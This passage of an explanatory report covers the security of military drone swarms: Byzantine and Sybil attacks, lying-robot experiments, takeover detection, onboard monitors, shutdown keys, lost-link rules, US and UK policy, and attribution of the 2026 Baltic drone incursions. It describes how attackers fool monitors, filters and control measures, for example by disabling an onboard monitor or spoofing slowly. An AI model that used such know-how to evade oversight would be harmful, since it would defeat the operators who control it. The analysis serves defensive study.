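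The protection also takes up a lot of radio time. In the original method, members repeatedly relay what others have told them. For ten members and three liars, this takes four rounds, and one order can generate up to 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 3,024 messages. Combining messages reduces that number, but the traffic could still burden a jammed link.

Signatures remove the 3*f* + 1 limit. If each drone signs with its own private key, B cannot forge an order from the commander. If the commander signs two contradictory orders, A and B can compare them and prove the contradiction. The honest members can then agree however many others are compromised. A tag made with a key the whole group shares, as in MAVLink signing, does not prove who sent an order, because any member could have made it.

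A compromised drone can still sign a false target position with its own valid key, and all ten drones may then agree on the wrong place. Lamport and colleagues acknowledge that agreement only ensures that everyone uses the same input, and they recommend several separate radars for a missile defence system. Their methods also assume that messages arrive within a known time, so that a receiver can tell when one is missing. Jamming can break that assumption. Signatures also do not help if the only path between two honest drones runs through a compromised one that does not pass messages on.

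### One attacker with many identities

The 3*f* + 1 rule is based on the number of machines, but a drone can count only the identities that send it radio messages. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* showed that one attacker posing as many members can defeat a system that relies on having many members. Suppose a group has nine honest drones and one compromised drone that presents itself as five members. The group appears to have 14 members and can tolerate four liars, but the compromised drone controls five. If it presents ten identities, it can outvote all nine honest drones.

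Douceur considered whether members could expose false identities by themselves. They could set every identity a hard computing puzzle at the same moment, since a machine posing as five members would have to solve five. But a machine with five times the computing power of the weakest legitimate drone could solve them all, and an enemy could use a much larger computer on the ground. Members could also vouch for newcomers, but if a newcomer needs three members to vouch for it, three compromised members can admit any number of false ones.

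His practical remedy is a trusted authority that certifies identities. An army can provide one readily because it knows which drones it is launching and can give each a separate certificate before take-off. This becomes harder if drones from other units or allied armies join in flight. The certifying office would also be valuable to an enemy, who could use it to issue false identities.

### Experiments with lying robots

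The best evidence on how a group can resist false reports from its members comes from small wheeled robots in laboratories. Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023), in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, had 24 robots drive over black and white tiles and agree on what share of the floor was white. The correct answer was 25 per cent. Up to nine of the robots always reported zero. With nine doing so and the other 15 exactly right, the plain average would be 15.6 per cent, which is 9.4 percentage points too low.

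Each robot had to spend digital tokens to submit a report, and earned tokens only if the report was close enough to the group's current estimate. Robots that sent false reports soon ran out of tokens and could no longer report. Even with nine of these robots, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points, though the group took longer to settle on an answer. The robots kept the reports and token balances on a blockchain, a shared record stored on every robot, so they did not need a central computer.

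Nine of the 24 robots sent false reports, more than the seven that the 3*f* + 1 rule allows. The result does not contradict the rule, because blockchain reports are signed and every robot receives the same ones. The false reports were also easy to reject because they were always zero.

Robots can defeat this filter by keeping their false reports close to the group's current estimate, as Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues found in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (2026). In their simulation of eight robots, the filter accepted any report within 10 percentage points of the estimate, so the lying robots reported 9 points below it. Each accepted report lowered the estimate, and the next was 9 points below the new one, so the group's answer moved towards zero. Slow GPS spoofing works in much the same way.

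Zakir and colleagues then let the robots vote to expel members. About every eight minutes, each robot listed those it suspected, and the group removed any robot named on at least half the lists. Each robot could use its own test, so a robot sending false reports could not learn the rule in advance and stay just within it. A new robot could vote only after submitting a set number of acceptable reports.

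The waiting period made a large difference. In one simulated attack, the researchers started with 12 honest robots, added pairs of liars at increasing intervals, and added two more liars after every removal. When newcomers had to submit ten acceptable reports, liars reached 80 per cent of the group but fell below a third by the end. When one report was enough, the liars voted out honest robots and remained in control. The researchers added no liars in the last 15 minutes, which made the recovery easier. Demonstrations with eight real robots had similar results, but the researchers ran each setting only once.

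The vote also expelled honest robots, especially when the false reports were subtle. An enemy could exploit this in a military group by making an honest drone's reports look suspicious, so that the other drones expel it.

When false identities outnumber real members, voting cannot work. In *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust*, Kaminsky, Vékássy and colleagues (2026) tested five honest robots that had to agree on a direction of travel while three attackers posed as nine members. Each robot examined the radio signal that carried a message rather than the message's contents, because the signal can reveal that several supposed members are using one transmitter. A single observation was unreliable, so each robot ignored a sender until it had strong evidence that the sender was genuine.

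In 35 trials, the honest robots never trusted a false identity and always agreed on a direction within the range of their starting directions. With an earlier method, in which robots trusted senders at first and excluded them later, about 70 false messages got through per trial, and the robots ended up with the wrong direction every time. The safer method needed an average of about 40 observations per link to classify every sender correctly, and about 91 in simulations with 500 honest robots and 500 malicious ones. A drone in the last seconds of an attack might not have time to make that many observations.

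Kaminsky and colleagues also had three robots build a shared map while an attacker replaced most of one robot's messages. The false messages added an obstacle that did not exist and hid a real hazard. Both errors entered the shared map when the robots had no protection, but the protection kept them out. However, the protection checks for signs of interference with a link or of several identities on one radio. A captured drone that sends false targets through its own radio and under its own name might show neither sign.

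### When every drone has the same flaw

Most of these defences rely on having enough honest members, so it matters a great deal whether drones fail separately or together. Suppose each of ten drones has an independent 1 per cent chance of compromise. The chance of losing four or more, which is too many for unsigned agreement, is:

P(4 or more) = Σ C(10, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(10 − *k*), for *k* from 4 to 10

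Here C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* drones from ten. The sum is about 0.000002, or twice in a million.

Now suppose all ten drones run the same software, and an enemy has a 1 per cent chance of exploiting a flaw in it. Exploiting that flaw would give the enemy all ten, which makes losing four or more about 5,000 times as likely. The average loss is still one-tenth of a drone, so an army that counted only average losses would miss the difference.

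An army could reduce this risk by running four different programs on the ten drones, with no program on more than three. A flaw in one program would then compromise at most three drones, which is within the limit. If each program had an independent 1 per cent chance of being exploited, the chance of two or more being exploited would be about 1 in 1,700. As with using several suppliers, the programs would have to be independent of one another, and the army would have to maintain all four.

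*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), by Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made shared failure central to a wider argument about autonomous weapons. Scharre measures a weapon's "damage potential", the harm it could do before a person corrects it. This depends on the weapon's explosive power, ammunition, speed of attack and range, and on how long a person takes to intervene. A Harpy, a single-use drone, can destroy only one friendly radar that it mistakes for an enemy one, while a reusable drone with the same fault and several missiles could keep attacking until it had fired them all.

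When one weapon is compromised through a software flaw, armies have to consider every weapon of that type in use, because all of them probably have the same flaw. Scharre warns of "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons attack their own side, and says that enemies have a strong incentive to cause it by hacking. Soldiers make mistakes too, but thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same one. A soldier may also recognise a radio order to attack friendly forces as a trick.

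Scharre's evidence includes the 2003 shootdowns of friendly aircraft, one of them a Tornado jet, by Patriot missile batteries. The people supervising the batteries failed to prevent the shootdowns, but they could stop the system afterwards. Scharre argues that a fully autonomous Patriot could have repeated the Tornado mistake many times.

Scharre gives stronger reasons to think a shared failure could be severe than to think it is likely. He accepts that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one controlled by people. People can also fail together if they have the same training or receive the same false information, but separate crews have more chances to notice a problem than identical copies of one program.

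Scharre prefers weapons that need a person's approval for each attack. Swarmer's operator gives that approval but can transmit to the drones only once a minute. The operator might therefore have to wait up to a minute to cancel a mistaken order, while the two bombers may be carrying up to 25 small bombs each.

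## Detecting a takeover and regaining control

An operator can't cancel a mistaken attack until somebody notices that the drone has gone wrong. A commander who suspects a takeover may have only minutes to decide what to do, and much of the evidence comes from the drone, which the enemy may already control.

Suppose the patrol drone is carrying one bomb and searching the north bank at 50 metres a second. Eleven other drones from its unit are also in the air.

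### The first odd readings

At 10:00 the control station shows a warning that the drone's satellite receiver and inertial system give positions 600 metres apart. The commander knows that at least one position is wrong, but not which. A worn sensor or spoofing could explain the difference.

If a drone compares its sensors, an attacker who falsifies one reading must falsify the others to match. This check can miss spoofing that changes a reading gradually. It also misses many takeovers, because a drone that obeys a forged order still navigates correctly and its sensors agree.

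At 10:02 a radar on the south bank shows the drone 1.5 kilometres east of the position it is reporting. This is better evidence because the radar does not rely on anything the drone transmits. If the radar crew is following the right aircraft, the reported position is false. Either false satellite signals have misled the drone, or altered software is sending the station a false position.

A harmless order can help to distinguish spoofing from a fault or a takeover. Suppose the operator tells the drone to turn west, which it would still do if spoofing were the only problem. The drone replies that it is turning, but radar shows it flying straight on. Its replies are therefore unreliable, and either something on board has broken or somebody else has command.

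An enemy who wants to attack with a hijacked drone eventually has to make it do something its owner did not order. A radar or another drone's camera can detect that, but the warning may come very late. An enemy who only wants to spoil a search can keep the drone inside its assigned area, where its track looks normal.

### Checking software from a distance

At 10:04 the station checks that the drone is running approved software, a process engineers call remote attestation. The station sends a random number so that old answers won't work, as in an IFF challenge. A security chip on the drone, separate from the main processor, combines that number with a digital fingerprint of the software the drone loaded at start-up. The chip signs the result with a key that never leaves the chip. The station then checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved version.

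The check needs a separate chip because altered software could otherwise pass by calculating the fingerprint from a saved copy of the approved program. The chip records each piece of software before it runs, so a hostile program that starts later cannot erase the record.

The patrol drone passes the check, but the commander knows only that it loaded approved software at start-up. An intruder could break into the running program after take-off without changing the record of what was loaded. An enemy with a stolen key wouldn't need to alter the software at all, because it would obey their orders. The check also cannot detect a poisoned model that the army approved or a hostile update that the manufacturer signed.

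A failed check would have been stronger evidence of tampering, but a check can also fail because a technician installed a new version and forgot to update the station's list.

| Check | What it can miss | Does it work if the drone's main software is hostile? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing sensors on board | Slow spoofing and forged orders | No. The software can report that the sensors agree. |
| Remote software check | Break-ins after start-up, stolen keys and poisoned models | Partly. The answer is useful if the security chip is intact. |
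| Radar or camera tracking from outside | Poor or dishonest work inside the assigned area | Yes. |

### A monitor on the drone

A drone out of contact cannot rely on a radar crew to detect an attack, so it must be able to detect one itself. Tufekci and Tunc (2026), in *Context-Aware Operational Security for Autonomous Drones*, tested a monitor on a drone they had built from common parts. A flight controller kept the drone stable, while a separate mission computer handled heavier work and ran the monitor, which examined sensor data and MAVLink messages.

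The monitor also tracked the stage of the flight, because an order to land is normal at the end of a mission but suspicious during take-off. A small neural network suited to sequences classified each run of 20 messages as normal or as one of four attacks: GPS spoofing, replayed messages, a flood of messages, or false orders inserted mid-flight.

The researchers flew the normal scenario and each attack ten times, collecting about 500,000 messages from roughly two hours of flight. They trained the network on 80 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest. It was right 98.08 per cent of the time, compared with 96.45 per cent for a network less suited to sequences. Detection took about a quarter of a second, most of it spent collecting the 20 messages. When the monitor detects an attack, it drops the suspicious message and can order the drone to return or land.

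The speed is encouraging, but the accuracy is less impressive than it looks. Versions that the researchers trained too briefly scored 80.77 per cent, and their scores match those of a monitor that always gives the most common answer. The full version's other scores are consistent with a monitor that missed one rare category completely and got everything else right. Tufekci and Tunc don't publish results for each type of attack, which would show whether this happened. Neighbouring 20-message runs also share 15 messages, so unless the researchers assigned each whole flight to either training or testing, the test data contained near-copies of the training data.

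False alarms could be a serious problem in daily use. The drone produced about 75 messages a second, and the monitor made a new judgement every five messages, or 15 times a second. If the monitor raised a false alarm in one of every 1,000 judgements during normal operation, the crew would get 54 false alarms an hour. A drone that went home at every alarm would rarely finish a mission, so an army would probably wait for several alarms in a row, which would delay the response. An enemy could also set off the monitor to make the drone leave.

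The monitor is most vulnerable to an attacker who controls the mission computer, because they can switch the monitor off or make it report that all is well. The study did not test this, since its attacks came from outside the drone. Putting the monitor on its own processor would help but would add cost and weight. On a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, the monitor used 3.5 of the four processor cores.

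### Revoking the drone's keys

The commander still cannot tell a fault from a takeover, but isolating the drone makes sense in either case. The ground station sends the other eleven drones a signed notice to ignore everything from the suspect one. The notice has a serial number so that an enemy cannot replace it with an older notice. The station then creates a new group key and sends it to each of the eleven, encrypted with that drone's individual key. Once they switch to the new key, the suspect drone can no longer read or send group messages, but it can still fly and drop its bomb.

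A drone that is out of contact does not get the notice. If each of the eleven drones has an independent 90 per cent chance of receiving it immediately, the chance that all eleven do is 0.9^11, or about 31 per cent. A drone that misses the notice continues to trust the suspect one. It also cannot read messages sent with the new key, so the change may cut off an uncompromised drone. The station could accept the old key for another half hour to give such drones time to get the new one, but the enemy could also use the old key during that time.

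If keys expire automatically, an army doesn't have to reach every drone to revoke them. But if each key lasts one hour, a drone on a six-hour flight without contact must carry six, and an enemy who opens it after the first hour gets the other five. The drone also needs a reliable clock, which it may set from satellite navigation signals that the enemy can spoof.

A list of approved machines, like Ukraine's list for Starlink terminals, stops unknown machines from joining, but it does not stop a machine that the enemy took over after the army approved it.

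### What a drone does when its link fails

Isolation has also cut the patrol drone's normal link to its station, leaving only a separate emergency channel for shutdown commands. At 10:05 the drone turns south and heads towards an artillery unit nine kilometres away. It is programmed to fly home if it loses its link, and its home airfield lies beyond the artillery unit. The commander knows the drone will reach the unit at 10:08, but can't easily tell from radar whether it is flying home or has been hijacked and is about to attack.

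Every lost-link rule gives an adversary something to exploit.

| Rule | What the owner gains | How an adversary could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Return | The owner may get the drone back. | Jam the link to end the mission, or also falsify the drone's position so that it "returns" to the wrong place, as Iran says it did with the RQ-170. |
| Loiter | The link has time to recover. | Keep jamming until the fuel runs out, or shoot at a drone that is circling in one place. |
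| Continue | Jamming does not stop the mission. | Alter the target list before launch, then jam the link so that the owner cannot cancel the attack. |
| Land | The drone does not fly on without supervision. | Jam the link over territory the adversary holds and collect the drone intact. |
| Self-destruct | The enemy learns little from the wreck. | Destroy many drones with nothing but a jammer. |

The best choice depends on the mission. A cheap attack drone that has already received its target can reasonably continue, but continuing is a poor rule for a drone that relies on its operator to tell soldiers from civilians. Self-destruction may suit a drone with secret equipment, as long as a short loss of signal cannot trigger it.

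The weapon can also follow a different rule from the aircraft. For example, an armed drone could loiter for a few minutes, disarm its bomb, and then fly home. These rules don't protect against an enemy who has replaced the drone's software, because that enemy can change the rules too.

An army can make a genuine return easier to recognise by giving its drones a different route home each day. At 10:06 the patrol drone is four kilometres from that day's route and is not heading towards it. The known position error of 1.5 kilometres is too small to explain that distance. The commander has good reason to think the drone is not following its return rule, though the cause could still be a damaged autopilot.

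### Who could steal the shutdown command?

Some machines accept a command that makes their weapons safe or stops their motors. The command is worth having if the harm it prevents is greater, on average, than the harm an enemy could cause by stealing it:

*p* × *s* × *H* > *q* × *L*

Here *p* is the chance that an enemy turns a drone against its own side during a campaign, *s* is the chance that the command then works, and *H* is the harm the command would prevent. The chance that the enemy steals the command and uses it is *q*, and the resulting loss is *L*.

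In a hypothetical campaign, *p* is 10 per cent, *s* is 50 per cent and *H* is 20 deaths, so the command prevents an average of one death. If the enemy has a 1 per cent chance of stealing the command, and disarming the whole fleet during an attack would cause 300 deaths, the risk of theft adds an average of three deaths. The army is therefore better off without the command unless it can reduce the chance of theft below 1 in 300.

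Dividing the fleet into groups with separate shutdown keys can make the shutdown command worth having. If there are ten groups, each key has a 1 per cent chance of being stolen, and losing one group leads to only five deaths because the others cover for it, then the average loss is 10 × 0.01 × 5, or half a death. But if the army stores all ten keys on one computer, a single break-in could still disarm the whole fleet.

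The chance *s* is easy to overestimate, because a command that relies on the drone's software may fail once someone has altered it. Civil authorities have a similar problem. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Rout and Kumar, 2025) notes that there are few ways to enforce a newly announced flight restriction on an off-the-shelf drone that an attacker has compromised. A separate receiver wired directly to the bomb's arming circuit would be more dependable, but its keys would also need protection.

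Another design keeps the weapon disarmed unless the station renews permission every few minutes. An enemy then has no shutdown command to steal, but can disarm the drones by jamming the station's signal.

### How long several approvals take

The rule that several officers must sign an order can also protect a shutdown command. Collecting signatures takes time, but the delay can be short if the officers can substitute for one another. Suppose five officers respond independently, each after an average of one minute, and their response times follow an exponential distribution, a common model for random delays. If any three signatures are enough, the average wait is 60 × (1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3), or 47 seconds.

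| Who must approve | Average wait | Distance a drone covers at 50 m/s | Chance of waiting over two minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One particular officer | 60 seconds | 3 km | 14% |
| Any three of five | 47 seconds | 2.4 km | 2% |
| All five | 137 seconds | 6.9 km | 52% |

Waiting for any three officers to sign is faster than waiting for one particular officer, who may be busy, but a commander already watching the screen could act in seconds. The officers' delays may also not be independent, and extra signatures do not help if the same false radar picture misleads everyone.

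It therefore makes sense to require more signatures for orders that could do more damage if the enemy misused them. In the patrol drone's army, one officer may isolate or disarm a single drone, but disarming the fleet requires signatures from three of five officers. At 10:06 the commander uses the emergency channel to order the suspect drone to make its bomb safe. The drone replies that it has done so, but the commander can't trust the reply because the drone sent a false one at 10:03, and the radar shows it still heading for the guns.

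The commander orders the air-defence crew to shoot the drone down while it is still more than four kilometres from the guns. Shooting it down by mistake would lose the army an aircraft with nobody on board, but if the drone has been taken over and the commander waits, the gun crews may die. The same evidence would probably not justify shooting at an aircraft with a pilot. The commander also has to consider where the wreckage will fall, as part of the legal duty to take precautions.

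The other eleven drones are a harder problem, because they run the same software and may have the same flaw. The commander can ask the five officers to disarm them all, but that may be what the enemy wanted. Recalling the drones a few at a time for inspection would be slower and leave part of the force in use.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Directive 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) contains the main American rules for such weapons. It covers autonomous weapons and those that attack only targets an operator has selected, but not unarmed drones.

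The directive counts enemy cyber-attacks, interference with suppliers, jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure. Designers must make failures less likely and less harmful. Protections against tampering and hacking must reflect what could happen if "unauthorized parties" interfered with the weapon. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or get further instructions from its operator. Operators also need clear information about the weapon's status and clear procedures for switching off its functions.

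Before the US military fields a new autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, officials must verify that testers have assessed it under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves. The military also needs a system for monitoring changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use that could cause failures. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if the military need is urgent. A legislative provision listed by AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, would require the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days.

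The directive leaves most technical choices to each weapons programme, including what a weapon does when it loses its control link, how to revoke keys, and how many people must approve a shutdown.

Its predecessor, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles from choosing new targets by themselves if communications failed. The 2023 version drops that rule, although it still defines semi-autonomous weapons as ones intended to attack only targets an operator has selected.

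The 2012 version warned of "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", while the 2023 version refers to those parties interfering with the system's operation. The newer wording is broader because spoofing can interfere with a drone without giving anyone control of it.

### Changes since 2025

In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending, and the Pentagon does not appear to have announced a new version by early December.

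The memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. CSIS notes that this requirement covers both the AI systems and the munitions they direct. The White House also wants to prevent any company or adversary from disabling an AI system that American forces depend on. These aims can conflict, because an adversary could use any remote means of stopping a system to disable it if the keys leaked.

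Congress may add more detailed rules. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require ways to intervene in or end an autonomous weapon's operation, backup mechanisms for manual control, and enough monitoring data for the people in charge, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could help commanders judge whether an odd reading was a common fault or something new. These provisions will take effect only if they are in the final law.

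The Pentagon has not finished carrying out its plan for responsible AI, which Directive 3000.09 partly relies on to make weapons resistant to spoofing and other attacks. A review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were incomplete in April 2026, though many of those may have nothing to do with spoofing. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reported that the office in charge of the plan had filled only three of its ten posts.

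The auditors also surveyed ten officials developing AI weapons and other military tools. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The survey cannot show how common the problem is, because the Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects and some of the ten officials' projects were at an early stage. But without such monitoring, the patrol drone might not have produced its 10:00 warning.

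### How Britain's rules differ

Britain's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, and the more detailed JSP 936, which followed in 2024, apply to AI throughout the armed forces, including in unarmed systems. They therefore cover a surveillance drone that uses AI but carries no weapons, which the American Directive 3000.09 does not. They may not cover an old weapon that selects targets without AI, although the American directive does.

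The British policy requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust and secure", with clearly defined means of human control throughout their life. It also rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The appropriate involvement depends on the weapon and the situation, so a commander can't tell from the policy alone whether a drone that has lost its link may continue its attack.

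## Establishing who directed an attack

The commander could order the patrol drone shot down without knowing who was controlling it. If it had reached the guns and killed their crews, investigators would have had to establish who built, launched and directed it. This work is called factual attribution, and it comes before any argument about which state is legally responsible.

### Maker, owner, launcher and controller

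The maker, owner, launcher and controller of a drone can be four different parties. The owner buys or captures it, the launcher prepares it and sends it off, and the controller decides where it goes and what it attacks. When Ukraine attacks a Russian port with a drone, the maker is usually a Ukrainian company, and Ukraine's forces own, launch and control it. If Russian troops recovered one of those drones, repaired it and flew it into Poland, only the maker would still be Ukrainian. If Russia instead spoofed the drone on its way to the port, the maker, owner and launcher would still be Ukrainian, but neither side would have full control over where it came down.

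The wreckage could look the same in all three cases. Suppose investigators initially think a Ukrainian launch is 19 times as likely as a Russian launch of a captured drone. If they then find a Ukrainian engine in the wreckage, the odds remain 19 to one, because either launch would have left that engine there.

Investigators faced this problem after drones and cruise missiles hit Saudi oil facilities at Abqaiq and Khurais in September 2019. The Houthi movement in Yemen said it had launched them. The United Nations found that the weapons were of Iranian origin, but a UN panel concluded that the Houthis had not launched them, because the weapons probably lacked the range to reach the sites from Yemen and had approached from the north. Iran denied any involvement, and investigators could not tell from the wreckage who had given the order.

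### What each kind of evidence shows

Engines, circuit boards and serial numbers can identify a drone's design and sometimes its production batch. They are much weaker evidence of who used it, since armies buy parts abroad and reuse captured ones. The Russian drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia, for example, carried American-designed Nvidia computers. Painted markings are even weaker evidence. A Ukrainian brigade said in November 2026 that it had intercepted two Russian Molniya drones with Ukrainian symbols on their bodies, according to UA.News' *Russian drones bearing Ukrainian symbols were detected in the Vovchansk area*. The brigade suspected that Russia planned to hit civilians and blame Ukraine. The symbols might also have been meant to make Ukrainian soldiers hesitate before shooting.

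A flight log is more useful because it can show the planned route, the positions the drone computed and the commands it accepted. But the explosion often destroys the log, and whoever reaches the wreck first can erase what is left. Unless the log is specially protected, anyone with the drone and a laptop can also rewrite it.

A log of cryptographically signed commands can help establish who directed an attack, but it can be forged if the drone and its station share one key, as in MAVLink signing. Someone who recovers the drone could extract the key and use it to sign false commands. If the station signs with a private key that the drone never holds, capturing the drone isn't enough to forge the log, though someone who has broken into the station still can.

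Radar can show where a drone came from, but the curve of the Earth hides low aircraft. Over flat ground, the greatest distance in kilometres at which a radar can detect a drone is roughly:

distance = 4.12 × (√a + √d)

Here *a* is the height of the antenna and *d* the height of the drone, both in metres. An antenna 20 metres up can detect a drone flying at 1,000 metres from about 150 kilometres away, but a drone at 50 metres from only about 48 kilometres. Estonia's radars detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently, according to ERR News' *Over 30 Ukrainian drones breached Estonia's airspace in 2026* (2026). A track with gaps may miss the turn that investigators most want to explain. Governments can also withhold or edit their radar data, so tracks from several countries are stronger evidence than a track from one country.

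Recordings of radio signals can show whether anyone was jamming or spoofing nearby, and investigators can locate the transmitter by using several receivers together. The recordings cannot show which drone the signals affected or what the transmitter's operators intended. Someone could also use software to fake a convincing recording, although it is harder to make a fake that matches recordings from independent stations.

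Intelligence, such as an intercepted order or an informant's report, is the best evidence of intention but the hardest for outsiders to check. Governments often publish only their conclusions to protect their sources. An adversary who knows that someone is listening can also plant a false order.

### Ukrainian drones over the Baltic states

All these limits mattered in 2026, when drones from Ukraine's attacks on Russian oil ports repeatedly entered the NATO members Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. The ports of Ust-Luga and Primorsk are on the Gulf of Finland, close to Estonia and Finland.

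The first cluster of incidents occurred within about 48 hours in March, Military Times reported. On the night of 23 March, a drone that had flown over Belarus crashed in the Varėna district of Lithuania. At around 2:30 a.m. on 25 March, another entered Latvia from Russia and exploded in the Krāslava region, about ten minutes after radar detected it. At 3:43 a.m., a third crossed from Russia into Estonia and hit the chimney of the Auvere power station, less than 50 kilometres from Ust-Luga, which Ukraine was attacking that night. Nobody was injured, and the station's output did not change.

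The head of Estonia's Internal Security Service, Margo Palloson, confirmed that the drone was Ukrainian. The commander of the Estonian Defence Forces, Andrus Merilo, said it had carried explosives and was either an attack drone or a decoy. Air defences did not intercept any of the three. Merilo explained that Estonia could not fire at a drone near the border if there was even a slight risk of the effects reaching Russian territory.

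Ukrainian officials later apologised for such incidents and said Russian interference had sent the drones off course, according to an Associated Press report carried by WTOP. The apology is better evidence of who launched the drones than the wreckage is, because Ukraine had nothing to gain from a false admission. The officials' account of the cause is less reliable, because blaming Russia was convenient for Kyiv.

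The political damage was greatest in Latvia. On 7 May stray Ukrainian drones entered the country, and one incident damaged an oil storage site whose tanks were empty. Defence Minister Andris Sprūds and Prime Minister Evika Siliņa resigned. UNIAN, summarising an article in *The Times*, describes the drone incident as only one cause of the coalition's collapse.

On 19 May a Romanian fighter jet based in Lithuania shot down a Ukrainian drone over southern Estonia. It was NATO's first interception of a drone over the country. Hanno Pevkur, then Estonia's defence minister, said the drone had probably been heading for targets in Russia, and told Ukraine to keep its drones as far from NATO territory as possible. The next day, people in Vilnius sheltered in underground car parks because of drone activity in Belarus.

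More incidents followed in the summer and autumn. French jets shot down a drone over Latvia in June, according to Fakti.bg's *Over 12 days* (2026). On 1 September, Estonia detected about a dozen drones near its border. One flew towards Narva but turned back to Russia before crossing, and half an hour later another entered the south-east of the country, according to Myronyshena (*Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks*, 2026). NATO jets shot down a drone over Lithuania two weeks later.

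ABC Color's *Drones se adentran en el espacio aéreo báltico* (2026) reports that on 11 November, during another attack on Ust-Luga, a drone entered Lithuania from Belarus, crossed briefly into Poland, and returned to Lithuania. It passed near Kaunas, a city of about 300,000 people, where it was not shot down because of the danger to residents. NATO aircraft tried twice to destroy it but failed, and one of their missiles fell near Biržai, close to Latvia. Apparently the same drone then crossed Latvia into Estonia. Three others approached Lithuania from Belarus that night but turned towards Latvia.

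Another drone flew briefly over Latvia on the night of 26–27 November. The Latvian army did not give its origin or type, Vesti.bg reported. By early December, Estonia had counted 39 Ukrainian drones on 12 days during the year. Six had crashed on its territory, including the one the Romanian jet shot down.

### Why did they cross the border?

The most widely accepted explanation is that the drones strayed because Russia protects its ports with transmitters that block and falsify satellite navigation signals. An investigation by Defense News had traced some of this interference to its source before the March incidents. The drones also appeared on nights when Ukraine was attacking nearby targets, so they were probably part of those attacks. The timing does not show what diverted them, since a drone with a faulty compass would also have appeared on those nights.

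Lithuania's foreign minister, Kęstutis Budrys, went further in May, saying that Russia was "deliberately" redirecting drones into Baltic airspace. Mārtiņš Vargulis, a former senior official in Latvia's defence ministry, gave a possible motive in the article that UNIAN summarised. He said stray drones let Moscow test NATO's air defences, reaction times and political decisions very cheaply, and cause friction between Ukraine and its allies. The motive is plausible, but neither man published an order, a signal recording or a flight log showing that Russia redirected the drones.

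The Auvere strike shows how hard it is to tell whether a drone was deliberately sent to the place it hit or only diverted from its target. A drone bound for Ust-Luga could reach Auvere if false signals shifted its computed position by the distance and direction from Auvere to Ust-Luga. A Russian crew might send those signals to save the port, without caring where the drone landed, or to hit Estonia. The signals would be the same in both cases, so only evidence of the crew's intent could distinguish the two.

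Ordinary navigation errors could send a drone astray without any Russian interference. Some targets were up to 1,000 kilometres from Ukrainian territory, and over that distance a heading error of one degree puts a drone about 17 kilometres off course, which could easily carry it across a border alongside its route. Somebody may also have entered the wrong settings. Simple drift does not explain the detour through Poland in November, but a failing navigation system might.

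Lithuania's chief of defence, Giedrius Premeneckas, thought it reasonable to assume that countermeasures had diverted the November drone. Three weeks later, Estonia's new defence minister, Martin Herem, said nobody could give a substantiated explanation for that flight. He listed human error, technical error and Russian air defence as possible causes of the incursions in general. Herem's caution seems right, since officials have published the drone's route but no data from its navigation computer.

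Moscow, by contrast, presented the crossings as deliberate. In March Russian media reported that the Baltic states had opened their airspace to Ukrainian drones. The claim appears to have started on Mash, a popular Russian Telegram channel, and the state television channel Rossiya 1 repeated it. On 19 May Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR, said that Ukraine was preparing to launch drones from Baltic territory and had already sent personnel to Latvia. It gave no evidence, and warned that NATO membership would not protect Latvia from "just retribution". Ukraine and the Baltic governments denied the claims.

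Herem has given the most detailed reply. He told parliament that Ukraine had never asked to use Estonian airspace and that the drones flew mainly over Russia, according to ERR News' *Defense minister in parliament*. He argued that if occasional overflights proved permission, Russia would be permitting the attacks too, since far more drones flew over Russia and for much longer. In December he added that thousands of drones had attacked Russian targets near Estonia, while only 39 had crossed the border, most of them for a few minutes. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, at most about 2 per cent of the drones entered Estonia, which would be surprisingly low if Estonia had opened a route for them.

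Varro Vooglaid, an independent member of parliament, objected during the debate that Ukraine was using the airspace whether or not Estonia had agreed to it. He suspected Estonia might have given permission, but admitted he had no information to show it.

Herem's case has gaps. Estonia's radars miss some low flights, so the number of crossings may be higher. The surviving wreckage neither confirmed nor disproved Ukraine's statement that it had not planned routes through Estonia. Even so, the claim of opened airspace has the least evidence of the four. The most likely general explanation is interference from Russia's defences, along with some navigation or preparation errors. Deliberate redirection may have happened in individual cases, but the published evidence does not identify any.

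### Warnings of attacks with captured drones

By the summer, the Baltic states and Poland had begun to worry about drones that Ukraine had not launched. In July Poland's defence minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, said Russia had captured a large number of Ukrainian drones and might use them against NATO or in a false-flag attack, staged so that someone else gets the blame. Defense News reported that the foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, had already predicted a staged attack on Russian territory that would give President Putin something to "respond" to.

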